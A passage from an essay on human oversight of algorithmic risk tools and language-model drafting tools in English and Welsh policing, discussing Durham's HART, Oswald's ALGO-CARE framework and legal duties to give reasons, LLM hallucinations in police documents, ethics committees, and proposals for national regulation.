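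The main disagreement is over what an agency must prove before it uses an algorithm. Green wants it first to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and to win public approval. The HART paper would let a force try an unproven tool under controls for a limited time. Green's rule is safer for suspects, but a force cannot easily produce the evidence without some kind of trial. Durham's blind exercise suggests a way to run one safely, since a forecast that officers cannot see cannot affect anyone's liberty. Green also thinks it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and Durham's officers were already doing the first part, deciding without the forecast.

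### Checking what a language model wrote

Large language models (LLMs), which can summarise, translate and transcribe, make oversight harder because an officer may read an LLM's summary instead of the case file. Officers who ignored HART's forecast still had the file.

In November 2025, Oswald's PROBabLE Futures project, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop of a day and a half on how to evaluate these systems. People from policing, government, industry and universities discussed four uses and tried out a system for each:

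- translating and transcribing a foreign-language audio file from a suspect's phone
- transcribing an interview with a vulnerable victim
- summarising body-worn video of a public order incident
- summarising case files for an officer who takes over an investigation.

In *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, the policy brief that followed in May 2026, Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues call human oversight "a fragile safeguard". They write that system design, workload and the limits of human attention affect whether it works. One participant asked, "Which human?" The question matters for the four uses because some officers cannot check the output. An officer who does not speak the language on the recording cannot check the translation. An officer new to an investigation has no knowledge of the case to compare with the summary, and another participant warned that an error at handover would persist.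 The victim's interview is easier to check, but someone has to listen to the recording again, which uses up much of the time the software saved.

For video, participants preferred time-stamped bullet points to a narrative, because readers draw inferences from a story. Ogbonna and colleagues therefore recommend "deliberate frictions", design features that make officers work out the meaning for themselves. They also want plain description, so a summary may state that a suspect walked into a room at 5:03pm, but not that the suspect walked in "suspiciously". A time stamp lets an officer find the right moment in the footage within seconds, but if the LLM left out an event, the officer would have to watch the whole recording to discover the omission.

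The brief recommends giving experienced officers priority access, since they may be better at assessing outputs. That view rests on participants' opinions, and the research Green reviews found automation bias among experts as well. Priority access could also create a problem later, because experienced officers have the most skill to lose. To counter this loss of skill, the brief proposes making officers do the task without the LLM from time to time. That seems sensible, though the brief does not specify how often would be enough.

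The brief's advice on time savings is the hardest for police forces to accept, because saving time is a main reason to buy these systems. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that officers who work faster may be accepting outputs uncritically, and that a lack of savings may mean officers are thinking. A lack of savings may also mean that the tool is poor. Time alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the brief's recommendation that evaluators examine how far officers really exercise the "final say" is more useful. A force could do this by planting known errors in test summaries and counting how many its officers find. The brief reports what workshop participants said but gives no such count, so its remedies still need testing.

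### When nobody knows that AI was involved

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that the chief constable of West Midlands Police had apologised for an AI error in the case for banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The force had relied on a result about an earlier match that never took place. The chief constable had understood it came from a Google search, but it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Ogbonna and colleagues cite the case as an example of the harm that LLM errors can do. Oswald chairs the data ethics committee that advises the force.

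The chief constable did not know that the claim came from an AI model, so automation bias does not explain the chief constable's mistake. It may explain why whoever used Copilot accepted the answer. By the time the claim reached senior officers, it looked like ordinary research by a colleague. Bullet points, friction and experienced reviewers would have done little good at that stage, because they only help a reader who knows there is an AI output to question.

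Oversight in such a case has to begin before the review. Whoever uses an LLM should record that they did, and the record should stay with the text as it passes up the force. Because people forget to disclose things, and a Google search can also turn up false information, a second safeguard is to require a source for every important factual claim and have someone other than the author open it. A reviewer who had asked for a report of the earlier match would have found that there was none, whichever tool the author had used.

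The brief recommends that forces inform the public, and the individuals who deal with them, when AI handles personal data, but none of its twenty recommendations covers labelling AI-generated text for the officers who will rely on it.

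## Who answers for the decision and what rules Oswald proposes

An officer's power to reject an output does not allow the suspect to contest it. A custody officer might use their discretion, weighing a high-risk forecast carefully against the file, and still agree with a forecast that mistakenly relies on another person's arrest record. Only the suspect may know about the mistake, and to point it out they have to know that the force used a tool and roughly what counted against them.

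Under "Challengeable" in ALGO-CARE, Oswald and colleagues ask how a force audits a tool once it is in use and how it notifies people when the tool informs decisions about them. They want notice only "as appropriate", which leaves a force some room not to tell people. Public law gives suspects a stronger basis for challenging a decision.

### Reasons and the gist

The right to be heard entitles a person to know the "gist" of the case against them before a decision is made, so that they can answer it. Public bodies sometimes have to give reasons afterwards. English courts have never imposed a general duty to do so, but Oswald argues in the 2018 article on administrative law that the case for reasons is strong where liberty is at stake or where reasons would expose a flaw.

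In Doody (1994), prisoners serving life sentences challenged how the Home Secretary set their minimum terms after taking advice from judges. The House of Lords held that the prisoners were entitled to know the gist of that advice, and to be given reasons if the Home Secretary departed from it. Oswald quotes the court's demand that the Home Secretary show "how his mind is working" and thinks it would apply equally to an official who uses an algorithm. The parallel is close because in both cases the decision-maker receives advice that the affected person cannot see.

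In Porter (2004), Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error. But Porter was a planning case, in which the rules already required written reasons. It sets a standard for reasons that an official must give, but does not establish that a custody officer must give any for refusing a suspect a place on Checkpoint. For detention, however, section 38, the bail provision, requires the officer to record the grounds in writing and normally to tell the suspect what they are. If the record said only "high risk", a court could reasonably doubt whether the officer had considered a curfew.

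Oswald suggests that the gist of a risk assessment could be the most important factors behind the score. Identifying those factors would have been difficult with HART, because a list of its predictors would not have shown which ones produced a given rating. Oswald warns that an opaque tool could obstruct the right to be heard, and that a tool that keeps learning could do so too, because nobody may be able to recreate its original output.

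### When an output needs explaining

Berk, the criminologist from the shoe-size example, and his co-author Bleich questioned what a judge would do with an explanation of why a model rated someone high risk. They see forecasting and explaining as different tasks. Oswald answers that the judge needs to find out whether something went wrong in the decision-making process. One example in the article is a system that predicts crime in an area from the previous months' incidents. The system may exaggerate the risk just after a carnival, and an officer who understands why can discount the warning.

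Under Oswald's test, an output may need explaining when someone must check that the training data fit the present case, when the output is likely to be flawed, or when individual rights and freedoms are at stake. The amount of detail depends on who needs the explanation, how quickly they must act and how serious the outcome is. A parole board has time, and its decisions can seriously affect both prisoners and victims, so it needs a thorough explanation. An officer at a suspected domestic assault may have to decide on an arrest within minutes. Oswald thinks details of a forecast's uncertainty may not help that officer but should be available to managers.

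This is realistic about the pressure on the officer, but anything managers learn later comes too late to help the person under arrest. Some warnings can also be read at a glance. HART rated one suspect low risk by two votes out of 509, and showing the word "borderline" on the screen would have alerted an officer to how close the vote was.

### Recording who gave way

Oswald also wants officials to state in their reasons for a decision whether they disagreed with the algorithm and, if they followed it anyway, why. This complements the 2017 proposal that officers document their overrides, because officers would also have to explain deferring to a forecast they disagreed with. Neither rule covers an officer who never formed a view, since that officer has no disagreement to record. Requiring officers to enter their own forecasts first, as Durham did, would fix this.

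Such records could also help settle an argument within the police. In their 2019 RUSI briefing paper, *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, Babuta and Oswald quote an officer who welcomed frequent disagreement with the algorithm because its absence would mean people were putting their judgment aside. Another officer in effect replied that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias". A force could compare overrides for suspects of different races with similar records and scores, which would give it some evidence about which officer's view fitted its own staff.

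### Whether this asks more of algorithms than of people

Oswald concludes that public law would not hold algorithm-assisted decisions to a higher standard than human ones, only to a standard adapted to how those decisions work. Oswald's demands may seem stricter than those placed on people, because patients often follow a doctor's recommendation without a full account of the reasoning. Oswald replies that doctors are trained and qualified, work under continuing oversight and must be ready to justify their recommendations. Judges face appeals. A famous study appeared to show that judges decide more favourably after a meal break, but Oswald notes that critics have attributed the pattern to the order of cases or to sensible time management.

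Oswald concedes that people's explanations may give only part of their real reasons. A model is in one way easier to examine than a custody officer, because an analyst can change a suspect's postcode and see whether the forecast changes. But a force can question an officer and discipline one who discriminates, and it can't do either to a model, so somebody else has to answer for the model. Under ALGO-CARE's "Explainable" item, a force considers whether it could call a data scientist to justify the tool, much as it would call a forensic pathologist.

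The objection is stronger when it concerns accuracy. The HART paper itself warned against expecting algorithms to meet an ideal of accuracy that does not exist, and Durham's officers did no better than HART.

### From controlled trials to national guidance

Because careful officers and good records cannot make up for a tool that does not work, most of Oswald's later proposals concern what should happen before an officer sees an output.

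In the HART paper, Oswald and colleagues propose "experimental proportionality", which would allow police to test new tools in controlled, time-limited trials. The law normally requires a police force that interferes with someone's privacy to show that the interference is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, but with a new tool the force lacks the evidence to do so. The time limit supplements officers' judgment, so that a failing tool does not stay in use merely because officers can overrule it. Fair Trials wants such tools banned. Durham used HART for at least four years, which is a long time for an experiment, and a time limit offers suspects little protection if the force running the trial can keep extending it.

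Babuta, Oswald and Rinik proposed outside controls in a 2018 RUSI report, which the University of Winchester summarises in *Police Use of Machine Learning Algorithms Needs New Regulatory Framework*. They wanted the Home Office to write codes of practice for trials, with an independent evaluation before any large-scale use. The College of Policing would write guidance on using algorithms in decisions, including how to present a prediction to the person it concerns, and would consider a course to help officers combine forecasts with their own expertise. The police inspectorate would check that forces followed the guidance.

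They also proposed a minimum standard of transparency. Police could use a machine learning algorithm for criminal justice only if someone could analyse it afterwards to see which factors produced a prediction. Suppliers would have to provide an expert witness if a case needed one. Read strictly, this standard would exclude today's LLMs, because even their developers cannot fully trace why a model produced a particular sentence.

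In their 2019 briefing paper, Babuta and Oswald argued that forces should test more than an algorithm's statistical accuracy. They warned that an accuracy test alone would miss automation bias, because it examines the algorithm and not the decisions officers make with it. They drew on two roundtables and on interviews with 13 people from law enforcement and five academic and legal experts. They also pointed out that a "low-risk" label can do harm if officers take it to mean that a person needs no support. They considered training on cognitive bias and fair decision-making essential.

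Their final report for RUSI followed in February 2020. According to RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, 69 people took part in the research, and it revealed widespread concern in law enforcement about the lack of national guidance. Babuta and Oswald wanted such guidance to focus on how officers interact with the tool and what they do as a result. Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020) lists further recommendations:

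- an assessment before each project that covers human rights, discrimination, accuracy and operational effectiveness together
- national guidelines from police chiefs and the Home Office, which the inspectorate would enforce through its inspections
- a national catalogue of the algorithms that inform operational decisions
- regional ethics committees, since a single force might not be able to afford its own
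- the name "classification and prioritisation systems" in place of "predictive policing".

The new name matters because an officer may find it easier to question a classification than a prediction. A later government-commissioned review of bias took up part of this agenda. RUSI reported that the review called on the Home Office to define the roles of national policing bodies in data analytics.

Five years after the report, Oswald's own research project was compiling a catalogue. For *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) searched public sources and held 16 interviews, including with officers from seven forces. They identified 58 tools, 57% of them commercial products from outside companies. Forces had deployed a third of the tools and tried out another 38%. Many tools served several stages of a case. Investigation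 had 43 tools, but charging decisions had only two, and trials or guilty pleas had one. Taka and colleagues suggest that this may reflect greater caution close to the main decisions. Their list is incomplete because many forces did not take part. By July 2026 the project's map included over 70 tools, according to *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the civil liberties group Liberty.

### The West Midlands committee

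Oswald has been able to test some of these ideas as chair of the West Midlands data ethics committee, which began work in 2019. The police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, set it up to review projects from the force's Data Analytics Lab. Under the West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), it advises the commissioner and the chief constable on whether each project should go ahead or change. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024) describe its role as "purely advisory" and note that it has no budget or powers. The chief constable can reject its advice, and Oswald thinks officers should likewise be able to reject an algorithm's recommendation.

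In *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI*, Oswald (2022) reports that the committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. Thirteen came from the Lab, and the rest from the Home Office or a national analytics project. One searched the force's data for disproportionate treatment by ethnicity and sex. Others studied what influences the outcome of rape cases and how young people become involved in serious violence. The committee commended the aims of most projects and published its minutes, which show the questions it raised.

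Oswald acknowledges the committee's weaknesses. It relied on the force's own explanations, could not start investigations, and had neither the remit nor the resources to question the wider policy of acting on risk scores. At the time of writing, it had not been able to monitor any tool in live use. Its members could ask how officers would treat an output, but they had no evidence of what officers actually did with one. The committee mainly reviews the Lab's projects, so it can also miss an officer's casual use of an AI assistant, as in the Maccabi Tel Aviv case.

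Independence is also a problem. Oswald acknowledges that a chair who studies her own committee may be too supportive of it, and she relied on published minutes and peer review to gain some distance. The 2024 study drew on 26 interviews, but Oswald led that too. It concluded that a committee can improve police AI if it has a clear function, visible support from the chief constable, genuine community members and operational officers who explain how they will use the outputs. In a later report on its ethics panel, the West Midlands PCC says that the commissioner and chief constable always give the panel's advice "due consideration". The PCC also reports that the commissioner's chief executive was appointed to the panel, which may give it more influence but makes it less independent.

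Oswald does not present ethical review as enough on its own. The three pillars in the 2022 article are law, with guidance for each policing context; scientific and ethical standards; and skilled people who are accountable for what they do. Independent scrutiny would apply to all three, and any national committee would need links to a regulator with enforcement powers. Responding to a government consultation, Oswald (2023) asked for review to be part of developing and buying a tool, with proper resources and a regular way to pass lessons to regulators and suppliers.

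### An invented detail, from draft to courtroom

When police use LLMs to prepare documents, it can be unclear who answers for those documents after they leave the station. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) list 15 policing tasks that forces could give to LLMs within five years, from answering questions about policy to drafting witness statements. They identify 17 risks and give 42 examples of how these could cause a case to wrongly continue or wrongly stop. Seven of the risks concern outputs, five system engineering, three inputs and two evaluation. The paper does not estimate how often these errors would occur.

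Hertfordshire Constabulary, for example, trialled a tool called ADA, which drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft described a woman "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview.

Suppose this woman is a suspect and does have brown hair. If the officer and the witness both miss the invented detail, the witness signs a statement that seems to help identify her. A prosecutor has to judge whether there is enough reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, and the invented detail makes a weak case look stronger. At trial, the witness testifies from memory and gives no description. The defence barrister asks why the statement contains one, and the jury may start to doubt the true parts of the evidence.

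Suppose the officer notices the invention and deletes it. Calder and colleagues write that the draft should still appear on the schedule of unused material, which lists what the police hold but the prosecution does not rely on. The defence could then use the draft to suggest that the witness had changed their story, so the witness can be open to attack even when human review succeeds. Several rounds of correction may also suggest that the police influenced the account. Hertfordshire had to disclose every version, which made more work for disclosure officers and prosecutors. Police and prosecutors have not yet agreed how to treat such drafts generally. A recording of the interview, kept with a log of what the software wrote, would be the best answer to the barrister.

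Cross-examination can expose an invented detail only if there is a trial, and 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea. In those cases, a false detail could pass from the statement into the case summary without anybody questioning the witness. A mistake about hair colour would hardly matter, but an invented threat could affect the sentence.

Calder and colleagues consider human review crucial for all 17 risks, yet they describe limits that training would not remove. Someone who checks a statement for inventions or omissions relies partly on memory. There is no correct summary to check against, so two careful reviewers may disagree. People who evaluate generated text also tend to focus on whether it reads well and resembles good human writing, so they can miss an invention that is fluent. Calder and colleagues recommend asking why a tool cannot present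 the information in raw form instead of prose. They expect better technology and agreed standards to reduce many of the risks, and they admit that they paid little attention to benefits. Officers also leave things out of handwritten statements, and nobody can tell which method is safer without error rates for both.

An officer can also distort an output before anyone reviews it. Cardoso reports that several rape convictions are under review because a Derbyshire detective gave a chatbot biased prompts. The detective allegedly told it to maximise the impact of victims' statements and to write briefings that would persuade prosecutors to authorise charges. Requiring an officer to approve the output would not have helped, since the officer was the source of the bias, but a record of the prompts would have. Calder and colleagues warn that without such a record, a court may ask whose version of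 events a statement gives.

### PoliceAI and the case for binding rules

In 2026 the government created PoliceAI, the National Centre for AI in Policing. As of July, it was not yet the regulator that Liberty wanted. Cardoso wrote that month that it would have the expertise to scrutinise police systems, but that the government still needed to give it the power to regulate them.

Liberty's case for such a regulator depends on the track record of voluntary controls. All police chiefs in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 committing them to transparent and accountable use of AI, but Cardoso says they have yet to keep that promise. Avon and Somerset Police said an ethics group reviewed its systems, but a records request in 2023 showed the group had never met, because the force had identified no model with potential ethical issues. The West Midlands committee is clearly better, since it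 meets every quarter and publishes its minutes. But it exists because local leaders chose to have one, and other forces may choose not to.

JUSTICE's *AI in policing* proposes an independent central body that would set mandatory standards through statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science. The body would help forces test tools against those standards and include a citizens' panel or assembly. JUSTICE, which contributes expertise to Oswald's research project, also wants human oversight that is "real, informed and supported", and effective redress for people harmed by a tool. Liberty wants an overarching law that can adapt to new technology. It also wants forces to receive money for new tools only if they show the tools are effective, safe and compatible with people's rights.

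Oswald's proposals share most of these aims but have relied more on guidance, inspection and advice. That approach is quicker to set up and easier to revise, but a chief constable can ignore advice. The controlled trials proposed in the HART paper would fit within JUSTICE's statutory codes. By 2022 Oswald was also asking for enforcement, so the remaining difference is mainly over how much to put into law.

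Liberty adds that a human must make the decision and be liable for it, but this does not specify which human. A custody officer usually knows less about a tool than the managers who bought it or the company that built it. If only the officer were liable, the force could blame the officer for a fault that only its managers could have found. In civil claims, the chief constable is already liable for officers' unlawful conduct on duty. Keeping the chief constable liable gives the person who can withdraw a tool a reason to check whether it works.
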